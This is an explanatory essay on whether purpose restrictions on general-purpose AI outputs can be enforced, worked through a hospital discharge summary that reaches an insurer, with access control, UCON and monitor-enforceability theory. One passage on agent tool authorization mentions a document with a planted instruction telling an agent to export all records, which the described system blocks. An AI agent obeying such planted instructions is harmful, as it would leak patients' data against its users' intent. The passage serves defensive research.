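# Can purpose restrictions on general-purpose AI outputs be technically enforced?

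## What does it mean to restrict the use of an AI output?

A purpose restriction is a rule that lets people use something for some ends but not others. Such rules predate AI. According to *Information Accountability* (2008), an article on privacy law and computing, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus analyse consumer data almost as they like to compute a credit score, but lets their clients use the score only for credit or employment decisions, not for marketing. In AI, a purpose restriction applies to a model or its output. For example, a company might offer a model for medical care and forbid anyone to use the model's text to price insurance.

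Purpose restrictions are hard to enforce on current AI for two reasons. A general-purpose model can perform a very wide range of tasks, so nothing in its design confines it to the permitted one. Its outputs are also mostly ordinary text, images and code, which anyone can easily copy. Whether software, hardware or cryptography can enforce a restriction despite these problems depends partly on computer security and partly on what counts as enforcement.

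### The parties, and a hospital

The provider is the organisation that develops a model and offers it to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. The user, usually the deployer's employee or customer, types the request. The recipient is anyone who later obtains an output, whether or not they agreed to any terms.

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" in nearly these senses but has no term for the recipient. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, as it stood in May 2026, lists 68 definitions, and none covers a company that merely receives something a model wrote. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition works well for a program that looks for tumours in scans, but it is much less useful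 for a general-purpose system, which the same article defines by its capability to serve a variety of purposes. In practice, the purpose at issue is often the declared use, meaning the use that a deployer or user has stated.

The running example is a hospital that deploys a general-purpose model and declares that it will be used only to write discharge summaries, which record a patient's stay, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. A doctor checks and signs each draft. Months later, one of these summaries reaches an insurer, which uses it to set the patient's premium.

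Using AI to draft discharge summaries is already close to routine in hospitals. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write summaries for 52 past stays at a group of London hospitals. On the nine cases held back for the final test, doctors would have signed three summaries as they stood, five after minor changes and one not at all. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a larger study of 1,294 stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that eleven physicians at Stanford used a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks on a live ward. A doctor has often rewritten part of a summary by the time it enters the patient's file, so any restriction on "the AI output" has to still apply after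 editing.

The insurer's part in the example is invented, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a similar hypothetical case in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. A university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from patients' voices, and an insurer obtains the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. As a real precedent for such transfers, they cite UK Biobank, a British health database that shared anonymised data with insurance companies. They also observe that people applying for insurance often have little choice about consenting to the use of their data, because their application fails if they refuse. An insurer may therefore get the discharge summary from the patient, without anyone stealing it.

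### What a restriction can attach to

A rule can apply to the training data, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), access to the model, or a single output. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose rules for the data and the model. Their data rule lets a developer train on a dataset only if it can prove the purposes for which the data was originally collected, and only if the new model keeps to those purposes. Their model rule bars anyone from training, using or transferring a model except for the purposes behind its training data. They deliberately don't focus on individual outputs, because they think the critical debate has concentrated on those and neglected the circulation of models.

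In the hospital example, though, the hospital used the model for its declared purpose, and only a page of text reached the insurer. One could argue that the insurer is using the model indirectly, but monitoring the model alone would reveal no violation.

Who can enforce a restriction depends on whether the user holds the model's weights or only has access to the model through a service. Carenzo and colleagues used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud, and whoever runs such a service can log requests or cut a customer off. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public, inside its own network. There, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. The model's developer cannot read those requests or cut off the hospital's access, so it could restrict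 the hospital only through the licence or through something built into the weights beforehand.

### Rules about content, persons and purpose

A content rule restricts what the output contains, for example by banning malware or sexual images of children. A person rule restricts who may request or hold the output, for example by allowing only licensed doctors. A purpose rule restricts what someone may try to achieve with the output. Discussions of AI misuse often fail to distinguish these rules, but the hospital example shows how they differ.

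Suppose the summary reports that a 54-year-old man has heart failure and needs a scan in six weeks. No sensible content rule forbids that sentence. A licensed doctor at the clinic requested it, and if the insurer also employs a licensed doctor to assess applicants, the person rule is satisfied in both places. Yet the same text leads to a scan at the clinic and a higher premium at the insurer.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the same point about fraud. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images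 made without consent, but a reader persuaded them to drop this exception because an image doesn't show whether the person depicted agreed. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that their thesis is too broad and that some safeguards do belong in the model. That seems right for content rules, but it does not help with the heart-failure sentence.

AI developers have partly adapted to this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training a model to keep its answer within safe limits, where the older method trained it to choose between complying and refusing. On "dual-use" requests, where the user's intention is unclear and the answer could serve good or bad ends, the new model gave safer answers than the one trained to refuse. This method replaces a rule about purpose, which nobody could apply, with a rule about content, which the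 model can apply. That is sensible for instructions on handling dangerous chemicals. It doesn't help with the discharge summary, because it is hard to see what a version useful to the cardiologist and useless to the insurer would look like.

Content rules can also block proper uses. The standard filter on the London hospitals' GPT-4 service classed some language in clinical notes as violent and blocked the requests, even though the declared use was proper. The hospitals had to install their own filter configuration.

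Providers' terms combine these kinds of restriction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibitions that bind every user and separate requirements for particular high-risk uses. It states that it does not categorically exclude any industry, so an insurer may well be a legitimate customer, and whether the insurer complies depends on what it does.

### Preventing, detecting, deterring

Enforcing a rule can mean preventing breaches by making them impossible, detecting them afterwards, or deterring them enough that few people try.

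Computer security began with the ideal of prevention, but Lampson explains in *Computer Security in the Real World* why security in ordinary life doesn't depend on it. House locks keep out little more than casual intruders. Burglary stays rare because burglars weigh the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The same calculation applies to the insurer. Suppose, for illustration, that better-informed premiums are worth £1 million to it and the chance of being caught is one in fifty. A fine would have to exceed £50 million to make the breach unprofitable. If detection improved to one in five, that threshold would fall to £5 million. Deterrence therefore depends on both detection and penalties, since detection alone deters only those who mind being found out.

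Lampson lists recovery, or undoing the damage, as a further line of defence, but remarks that it does nothing for secrecy because nobody can make a reader forget. Recovery is slightly more useful for purpose restrictions, because a court or regulator can reverse a decision that relied on a prohibited use. *Information Accountability* gives the example of Alice, a mother who reads widely online about her child's chronic illness and then fails to get a job. She suspects that a background check flagged her as likely to bring high health costs. The article locates the harm in the employer's decision and not in the disclosure of her reading, which she might have been happy to make public. Similarly, an insurer that used a summary to set a premium when it was not allowed to can refund the money, provided that somebody finds out how it arrived at the figure.

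### The reference monitor

The standard mechanism for prevention comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts, who pose the same problem as a deployer that has signed the terms and intends to break them. Anderson's panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a component that every relevant action must pass through and that can allow or block it. The monitor consults a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in the cells.

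The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to test completely. A Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify, so it could not serve as the monitor either.

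Because a monitor must not be bypassed, it also has to be where the restricted use happens. A monitor in the hospital's records system can detect a doctor opening, copying, printing or sending a summary, but not anyone using it to set a premium, because that happens on the insurer's computers or in an underwriter's head. The hospital could block all transfers to insurers instead of restricting their purpose, but that would also block transfers it wants to allow, since the insurer may need the same summary to pay the hospital's bill. It also would not cover the patient's own copy, which never passes through the monitor.

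The alternative is to put a monitor on the recipient's machine. Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* sets out usage control (UCON), a family of access-control models that keep checking conditions while a resource is in use. The paper distinguishes monitors on the server from monitors on the client. Only a client-side monitor can govern a file after its owner has passed it on. It requires hardware and software on the client that the owner can trust, and the insurer would have to accept them.

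### Where a control could act

The summary passes four points at which somebody could apply a control.

| Point | Who could act | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output | Provider | The account, the declared use, the request |
| During the session | Provider and hospital | The pattern of requests over time |
| Inside the hospital's systems | Hospital | Who opens, edits, copies or sends the summary |
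| After the text has left | Insurer | The pricing decision itself |

If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, as in Yuksel's case, the provider's entry in the table no longer applies. In either arrangement, whoever commits the forbidden act is also best placed to observe it.

The question then has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is whether technical means can make undeclared use impossible, so that the insurer cannot price with the summary however hard it tries. A single workable evasion makes the answer no. The weak form is whether technical means can make undeclared use harder, more visible or easier to punish, and the answer is a matter of degree and involves trade-offs. *Information Accountability* argues for judging enforcement by the weak standard, since people obey most laws without anything making disobedience impossible. Lampson identifies national security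 as the setting where that reasoning fails, because the stakes are much higher and no police or courts are available to punish the attacker. Which form matters for a given restriction depends on whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards and whether the person who caused it could be penalized.

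## Can software tell what purpose an action serves?

To enforce a purpose restriction directly, a reference monitor would need information about why someone wants a record or a summary. The simplest way to get it is to ask the requester. In purpose-based access control, each piece of data has a list of permitted purposes, and the system compares the purpose stated in each request with that list.

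### Checking a declaration

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) describes an early design, using an imaginary online bookseller as its example. Alice lets the shop use her data only to complete a purchase, while Bob also accepts book recommendations. The database stores these purposes with their records. When a program that builds recommendations labels its query "recommendations", the database returns Bob's orders but not Alice's. The database also checks whether the person or program making the query may use that label, and whether the label covers the fields requested. Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, can't get credit card numbers with a query labelled "purchase", because only the billing program may read them for that purpose.

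Mallory can still steal every customer's email address. Customer service needs those addresses to answer questions about orders, so his query passes every check. Agrawal and colleagues therefore add a detector that compares each query with earlier ones with the same label. If customer service normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, a query for the whole customer list stands out. A query for one address, belonging to someone Mallory wants to harass, probably would not.

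Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the top, "marketing" below it, and narrower kinds of marketing below that. Permitting a purpose also permits every purpose below it. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose above or below it, and overrides any permission. If a customer allows all purposes except third-party marketing, a request that declares "administration" succeeds, but one that declares "marketing" fails because marketing in general would include the third-party kind.

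This settles whether the declared purpose is on the list, but not whether the declaration is true. Byun and colleagues have users state their purpose, and the system checks that the user's role entitles them to state it. The entitlement can be limited to certain members of a team or to business hours. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) attaches conditions to the purposes themselves and takes more of the user's circumstances into account. These refinements restrict who may declare "treatment" and when, but a doctor on duty who looks up a neighbour's record out of curiosity can still declare it. The thesis *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) notes that the literature had mostly treated purposes as labels with little or no meaning of their own.

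### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible, and the plan would achieve the purpose less well without that action.

Their example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He X-rays a patient and sends the patient's record to his practice. US health privacy law permits this for treatment, and he says treatment was the reason. The hospital's auditor suspects he wanted the fee.

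If the X-ray had already shown the doctor the diagnosis, sending the record was redundant, meaning that he could have treated the patient just as well without sending it. Tschantz and colleagues don't require an action to be necessary for a purpose. A doctor who could consult a specialist or order an MRI scan doesn't need either one in particular, but whichever he chooses is for diagnosis. The action also doesn't have to succeed, since a test can fail and still have been for treatment.

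They formalise this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- a set of actions, such as "send the record";
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

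The purpose enters through the reward. A model of treatment awards points for a diagnosis, while a model of profit describes the same hospital but awards points for fees. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and then acting as well as possible, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The sum is over all possible next states.

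In the X-ray model, a diagnosis earns 12 points. The X-ray is clear enough for the doctor to diagnose from it 90% of the time. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which works 80% of the time. The model doesn't specify the discount factor, so this example uses 0.9. With a clear X-ray, diagnosing at once is worth 12 points and sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. With an unclear X-ray, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and no other action leads to a diagnosis.

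### What an audit can conclude

The audit checks each step in a log of the person's actions against the model. It rejects the purpose if a step was impossible in the model, if another action had a higher value, or if the step was worth no more than stopping. A doctor who sent a clear X-ray to his practice fails, because sending it was worth 10.8 and the best alternative was worth 12. A doctor who sent an unclear one passes, but he may still have sent it for the money.

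The meaning of an audit result depends on the rule. If doctors may share records only for treatment, a failed audit shows a violation, provided that the model is right. If they may not share records for profit, the auditor runs the test with profit as the reward, and a failure shows that the doctor complied. A pass is inconclusive under either rule. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor enforcing a ban on profit-seeking should save effort by investigating only logs that fit profit and don't fit any permitted purpose.

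They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose. They think this matters little, because someone who passes the audit is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. This is persuasive for the X-ray, because the patient needed the test. A doctor who cared only about fees would presumably send the clear X-rays too, and the audit would catch him. The argument holds only if the harm lies in the act the auditor can see.

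A smaller example with invented numbers illustrates the audit's two main tests. Suppose a patient's treatment currently scores 0.6. Sending the record to a specialist would raise the score to 0.8, while sending it to an advertiser would leave the score unchanged. The reward is the gain in score, and γ is again 0.9.

Sending the record to the specialist at once is worth 0.2. Sending it to the advertiser first delays that gain and reduces it to 0.18, so the audit rejects the step as worse than the alternative. Sending it to the advertiser afterwards adds nothing, so the audit rejects the step as redundant. In either order, the disclosure to the advertiser can't have been for treatment.

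The conclusion is reliable only if the scores are. A hospital manager might argue that the advertiser's payment for records funds nursing hours, which would raise the score by a further 0.01. If the auditor accepts that figure, selling the record after consulting the specialist passes as treatment. The mathematics doesn't determine whether such indirect benefits should count, so a person has to decide.

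### What people mean by "purpose"

Earlier methods generally treated an action as being for a purpose if it advanced that purpose. To find out which account matches ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allowed this only for the purpose of treating the patient. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded or failed.

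They received 207 completed surveys and excluded 20 people who got two or more factual questions about the stories wrong. The table shows how many of the remaining 187 said the case worker had obeyed the policy.

| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Cutting costs | 24% | 17% |

The goal made far more difference than the outcome. This is good evidence for the planning account, though the design favours it somewhat. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning the case worker's plan in every story may have led people to think about plans. About a quarter of participants also accepted a disclosure made to save money when it turned out well.

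However, the case worker did the same thing in every version, and participants could tell the versions apart only because the story stated the goal. This is a problem for enforcement because an auditor has a log of the actions but no story stating their goal.

### One request, two purposes

This difficulty is more acute with the hospital's discharge summary. A hypothetical company runs clinics and also sells health insurance, and has declared that its staff will use a general-purpose model only for patient care. An employee opens a record and types "summarise this record". The gains below are invented, and each request can produce its gain only once.

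| Request to the model | Gain for care | Gain for pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the record | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Draft a follow-up letter to the patient | 0.05 | 0 |
| Estimate the patient's future claims | 0 | 0.05 |

An employee would ask for the summary first whether they were planning care or setting a premium, so the audit can't distinguish the two purposes from that request. If the employee then asks for an estimate of future claims, the log is no longer consistent with planning care, because the letter would have been more useful for that purpose. But if the employee copies the summary into a spreadsheet and makes the estimate there, the log contains only the first request.

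In the employee's case, it does matter that the auditor can't tell the right reason from the wrong one. The doctor with the unclear X-ray did what a conscientious doctor would have done, and nothing worse followed. The employee's request is just as innocent, but the harm comes in a later step that isn't in the log.

Estimating probabilities instead of reaching a definite verdict doesn't help much. Some research on plan recognition, which infers people's goals from their actions, estimates how likely each goal is. Suppose one user in 1,000 is working on prices, the rest are working on care, and they all ask for a summary. After seeing a request, the auditor should still put the chance that it is for pricing at one in 1,000. Even if the pricing staff were twice as likely to ask, the chance would rise only to about two in 1,000. An auditor needs requests that people with one purpose make much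 more often than people with the other, but a summary is useful to almost anyone.

### Auditing the use of information

An auditor could look at the pricing decision instead of the request. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), also by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, offers a way to do this. Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. Its database returns gender as part of a larger record, so an auditor can tell from a log that the network opened the record, but not whether it used the visitor's gender.

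The network has three advertisements. The first scores 9 with women and 3 with men, the second scores 7 with everyone, and the third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. Looking up a visitor takes one step, which reduces a score of 9 to 8.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. That is still higher than 7, so a network allowed to use gender would look visitors up and show each one the advertisement that scores 9.

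The auditor then works out what the network would do if it couldn't distinguish women from men. This requires a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the planner has to infer it from observations. The auditor merges all observations that differ only in the forbidden information, then finds the best plan based on the merged observations. If visitors are equally likely to be women or men, the first and third advertisements average 6, so the best plan is to show everyone the second. A network that shows women the first advertisement and men the third fails the audit.

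In the insurer's case, the method compares the premium the insurer charged with the premium it would have charged without the discharge summary. This is much closer to what the hospital cares about than any check on the request. The method would also correctly pass the insurer if the patient had already disclosed the heart failure on the application form, because the summary would then make no difference to the premium.

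Passing the audit doesn't prove that nobody used the information. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish a "cognitive" definition of compliance, on which the planner ignored the information, from a "behaviorist" one, on which the planner acted as if it had. Their audit tests the second. Suppose the all-purpose advertisement comes in two equally effective versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. The network has used gender, but each choice on its own is consistent with ignoring it. Tschantz and colleagues point out that this gains the network nothing in marketing, so it must have some other motive. An auditor could still detect the use of gender by comparing how the network treats many women and many men.

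The larger obstacle is access, because the audit needs a record of the insurer's decisions and a model of how it sets prices. Tschantz and colleagues note that some auditors may have the authority to demand such a model and can then check it against what the company did. An insurance regulator might have that authority, but a hospital or an AI provider usually would not.

### Applying the audit to a general-purpose model

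The audit compares each action with the alternatives, so the auditor has to know what else the user could have done. The X-ray example has three medical actions and six states. A general-purpose model accepts any text as a request, so its users have no fixed list of actions, and their possible goals are nearly as varied.

The number of states grows quickly even in a modest model. Tschantz and colleagues (2012) simulated doctors who could read patients' records, study medical literature or treat patients, with each state recording the doctor's most recent actions. With two recorded actions, the model had 1,088 states and an audit took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three, it had 16,250 states and an audit took up to 70 minutes. Their formula gives 287,712 states for four. Faster computers and approximate methods would shorten the running time, but someone would still have to write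 down the options and scores for every kind of work people do with the AI model.

A language model could perhaps draft that list, which would remove much of the labour, but the audit would still assume that users plan perfectly. It treats any action short of the best as evidence of another purpose, and the authors admit that this standard is unrealistic. A tired doctor who asks for the same summary twice has taken a redundant step, which the audit would count as evidence of another purpose. On a service with many users, such false alarms could easily outnumber real violations.

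People also pursue several purposes at once. An earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), describes a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give in Washington. He would rather drive to either, but he can attend both only by flying. The lecture's organisers could object that he would have driven if he hadn't had the meeting, so he didn't fly for the lecture. His employer has even less reason to pay for a flight to Washington. Yet it seems reasonable for the organisers to reimburse the flight. The paper concludes that combining both purposes in one weighted score doesn't capture how people plan, and it leaves the problem open. Hospitals constantly face this problem, since one discharge summary may serve both treatment and billing.

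### Inferring purpose from the surrounding work

Some researchers infer purpose from the process in which an action occurs. If a doctor opens a record after admitting a patient and before ordering a test, the system classifies the access as treatment. This improves on asking users to state their purpose, because a false declaration then has to fit a plausible sequence of work. But according to Tschantz and colleagues, someone must still decide by intuition which sequences belong to which purpose. They propose using the planning model instead. The approach suits a hospital's records system, which records both the admission and the test, but it is much weaker for a chat window that receives only the pasted text.

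*Privacy through Accountability*, a survey of this research, describes a program that checks incomplete logs against privacy laws. The program tests some conditions automatically, such as those about timing, and lists the conditions about purposes and beliefs for people to check.

Recent work with language models avoids the question of motive by redefining intent. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider AI agents with broader permissions than a given task requires, such as an agent that can both read records and export them in bulk. When a user asks the agent to summarise this month's records, their system turns the request into a short-lived certificate that allows reading and summarising. The system also hides the export tool and checks each action the agent proposes. If a document contains a planted instruction to export everything, the certificate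 doesn't cover that export.

In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe actions. It accepted some proposals that went beyond the user's request, at rates between 9% and 27%, but only as drafts that it did not carry out. A stricter version removed these but was substantially less useful.

This is useful protection against an agent that departs from its instructions. But Zhu and Wang define intent by what the user asked for, not by the user's state of mind. The employee who wants a summary to set a premium would get a valid certificate, because he asked for a summary.

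### Replacing purposes with checkable rules

Tschantz and colleagues suggest a more practical use for the theory: working out in advance what a purpose implies, then enforcing a simpler rule. In their simulation of doctors with access to a regional store of records, a typical patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a particular doctor. Reading that patient's record made sense for treatment only if it would improve care about 9,700 times as much as general study would. From this result, a manager could set a rule that doctors may read only the records of patients they are likely to see, which software can check against the appointments list.

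In the 2011 version, they make a similar point about motives that nobody can disprove. They suggest that many hospitals would forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion, even though this sometimes blocks a referral the patient needs. The company with clinics and an insurance business could likewise bar its pricing staff from the clinical assistant and the records it produces. The software would then only have to check where an employee works, and the company would accept that the rule sometimes stops a pricing analyst who has a good reason to read a summary.

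## What can usage control (UCON) enforce, and where?

Usage control (UCON) extends ordinary access control, which decides only once, at the start. It adds checks during use and keeps track of what each user has already done. A hospital might allow each ward fifty summaries a day from a clinical assistant, require doctors to accept the terms first, and end a session when the doctor's shift ends. Ordinary access control handles such rules badly, but it is enough for a rule that bars pricing staff from the assistant, which needs only one check, at login.

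### The components of UCON

Park and Sandhu build their model from eight components. Five of them describe the situation: the subject who wants to use something, the object they want to use, the attributes of each (such as a doctor's role or an e-book's price), and the right they want to exercise, such as reading or printing. The other three determine whether the use may go ahead:

- An authorization is a test of the attributes, such as whether a reader has enough credit to pay for the e-book.
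- An obligation is an act that someone must perform before or during the use, such as accepting a licence. It can fall on a third person. In one example, a surgeon may operate only after the patient has agreed to a consent form.
- A condition is a fact about the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of the device.

Attributes can be mutable, meaning that using the object changes them. In the access matrix, the traditional table of who may do what, a permission allows repeated use until someone revokes it. In UCON, a permission can run out through use, and the system determines permissions anew for each request.

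Each basic model combines a type of test, when the test happens (before or during use), and when any attributes change (never, before, during or after use). That gives 24 combinations, of which Park and Sandhu keep 16. For example, they drop those in which a condition changes an attribute, because checking the clock does not change the reader's attributes.

The simplest model, preA0, tests an authorization before the use and changes nothing:

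allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

A subject s may exercise a right r on an object o only if their attributes, ATT(s) and ATT(o), pass the test preA. Passing does not guarantee permission, so designers can add further requirements.

The model preA1 also changes an attribute before the use begins. For pay-per-use reading, the rules are:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

preUpdate: credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

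A reader with $25 can open a $10 book twice. The third attempt fails because only $5 remains.

The model onA0 moves the test into the period of use. Anyone can start, and one rule then applies for as long as the use lasts:

if onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r) is false, then stopped(s, o, r)

The system stops the use as soon as the test onA fails. Park and Sandhu's main example of ongoing checks is a file that ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person opens it, the system lets them in and ends the session that started earliest.

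Purpose is not one of UCON's eight components, so a designer has to represent it as an attribute. UCON then has the same weakness as purpose-based access control, since the check is only as reliable as whoever supplies the attribute. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that attributes need a trusted source, but leave this to whoever implements the model.

### Making the timing precise

The original model describes the order of events only informally. Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, treat each access as a process with six possible states: initial, requesting, denied, accessing, revoked and ended. They write policies in a temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold over a sequence of states. With the logical symbols for time replaced by words, preA0 becomes:

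permitaccess(s, o, r) → once(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p)

If the system grants access now, then at some earlier moment the subject requested it and the test p held. An ongoing check becomes:

always(¬p ∧ state(s, o, r) = accessing → revokeaccess(s, o, r))

Written this way, the rules have to state when the system runs the test, which the informal version leaves out. The system could run it when the request arrives, when it grants access, or continuously in between. If a regulator suspends a doctor's licence after the request arrives but before access is granted, only a system that tests on arrival would admit the doctor. Zhang and colleagues choose to test on arrival, partly because the update in preA1 can make a later test fail. For example, a reader with exactly $10 passes the test for a $10 book, but would fail a second test after paying because the balance would be zero.

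They also prove that eight rule templates are enough to write any UCON policy, which they call "trivially true by definition", and that at least one system can satisfy any set of rules built from different templates. Both results concern the policy language, so they don't show that a real system enforces its policies. The formalisation also assumes that every update happens instantly, and it specifies one access at a time. Real systems have many users at once, and *Specifying a Usage Control System* (Schöpp, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies concurrency, obligations and continuous control as the difficult parts of specifying a practical system.

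The most important limit for AI outputs is that, as Zhang and colleagues state, no access control applies after a subject finishes using an object. When the object is a model, use ends when the text arrives.

### UCON applied to a model's API

A deployer's software sends requests to a provider's model through an interface called an API. The table shows how UCON could describe the hospital's access to one.

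| UCON component | In the hospital's case | Common practice on commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The hospital's account | Yes, through accounts and keys |
| Subject attribute | Declared use: discharge summaries | Sometimes, on a form at sign-up |
| Object | The function "summarise a record" | Partly, since most functions accept any text |
| Prior obligation | Accepting the provider's terms | Yes |
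| Mutable attribute | Number of requests this month | Yes, for billing and rate limits |
| Ongoing check | Whether the account is still in good standing | Yes, usually from the next request |

The right in this case is to call the function. In UCON's notation, with h for the hospital and f for the function, the policy is:

allowed(h, f, call) ⇒ use(h) ∈ uses(f) ∧ accepted(h, terms) ∧ count(h) < limit(h)

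preUpdate: count(h) = count(h) + 1

stopped(h, f, call) ⇐ status(h) = suspended

The first line requires that the hospital's declared use is on the function's list, that the hospital has accepted the terms, and that it is below its limit. The second adds one to the count before each call, and the third ends a call if the provider suspends the account.

Suppose the hospital discharges about 1,800 patients a month and the provider sets a monthly limit of 2,000 summaries. If someone uses the account to summarise 30,000 old records for an insurer, the counter stops them after 2,000, but someone who wants to summarise only fifty could do so without reaching the limit.

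Commercial services already have most of the components for usage control, but they generally don't compare each request with the customer's declared use. Adding that comparison would be easy but would achieve little by itself. The hospital's declared use is the same for every call, and if the function is a text box connected to a general-purpose model, a user can ask it to estimate a patient's future insurance claims. That request would still pass the check because it comes from an approved customer calling an approved function.

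The ongoing check also adds little for a typical request. The request lasts seconds, so stopping it partway has mostly the same effect as refusing the next one. The check matters more for an AI agent that works for hours on one task.

Park and Sandhu call anything that results from exercising a right a derivative object, and argue that it needs usage controls too. Their example is the log created when someone plays a music file. The listener has rights over the log, such as the right to delete her name from it, and the music distributor becomes the party whose use is controlled. By this definition, a discharge summary is a derivative object of the hospital's call to the model. The patient is what Park and Sandhu call an identifiee, someone whom the data identifies and who may hold rights over its use.

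However, they leave the relations between these parties to later work. They also don't explain how the monitor needed on the insurer's computers would work, noting only that how far anyone can trust it depends on the business. UCON can therefore express a rule for the insurer but doesn't supply the means of enforcing it there.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Suppose the insurer did accept a monitor on its own computers. It might still be impossible to enforce the exact rule the hospital wants.

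Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), works out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it before a forbidden step. The policy has to meet three requirements:

1. The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without knowing what would have happened in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
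3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Roughly, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and it then halts the program at any attempt to send. This is a little harder than it sounds, because the monitor must recognise every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

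A rule that customers must eventually receive what they paid for fails the second requirement, because a late delivery can always satisfy the rule. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Restrictions on information flow fail the first requirement. Whether one value influenced another depends on what the second would have been if the first had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information.

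"No premium may depend on the summary" is a restriction of this kind. Suppose the insurer's computer opens the summary and then quotes £900. The insurer has complied if it would have quoted £900 anyway, but it has broken the rule if it would have quoted £700 without the mention of heart failure. The monitor observes the same two steps in both cases, so it can't allow one and stop the other. The audit that Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed for information use avoids this problem by using a model of how the company makes decisions, which a monitor of this type lacks.

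A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the desired one. For example, it could prevent the pricing program from running for any applicant whose summary someone at the insurer has opened. This rule has the same structure as the rule against sending after reading, so two states per applicant are enough. But the monitor also stops acceptable runs, as Schneider points out for stricter policies in general. An insurer that opened the summary to pay a hospital bill could no longer offer that patient a quote, even one based only on age.

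### Blocking an action and merely seeing it

Being a safety property isn't sufficient either, because the monitor must have power over the right action. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time.
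- The system must deliver within three units of time after every request.

Both rules are safety properties, but only the first is enforceable. Under the first rule, the monitor can't block the failure or the passage of time, but it can count the time units and block logins until enough have passed. The second rule is violated only when the clock moves past the third unit, which no monitor can prevent.

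A policy is thus enforceable only if the monitor can always block the action that would complete a violation. Basin and colleagues prove that this condition, once formalised and combined with a requirement that the checks be computable, is both necessary and sufficient. For policies expressed as regular languages, a simple class of formal languages, an algorithm can decide whether a policy is enforceable, although the computation can be very demanding. For context-free languages, a richer class, they prove that no such algorithm exists.

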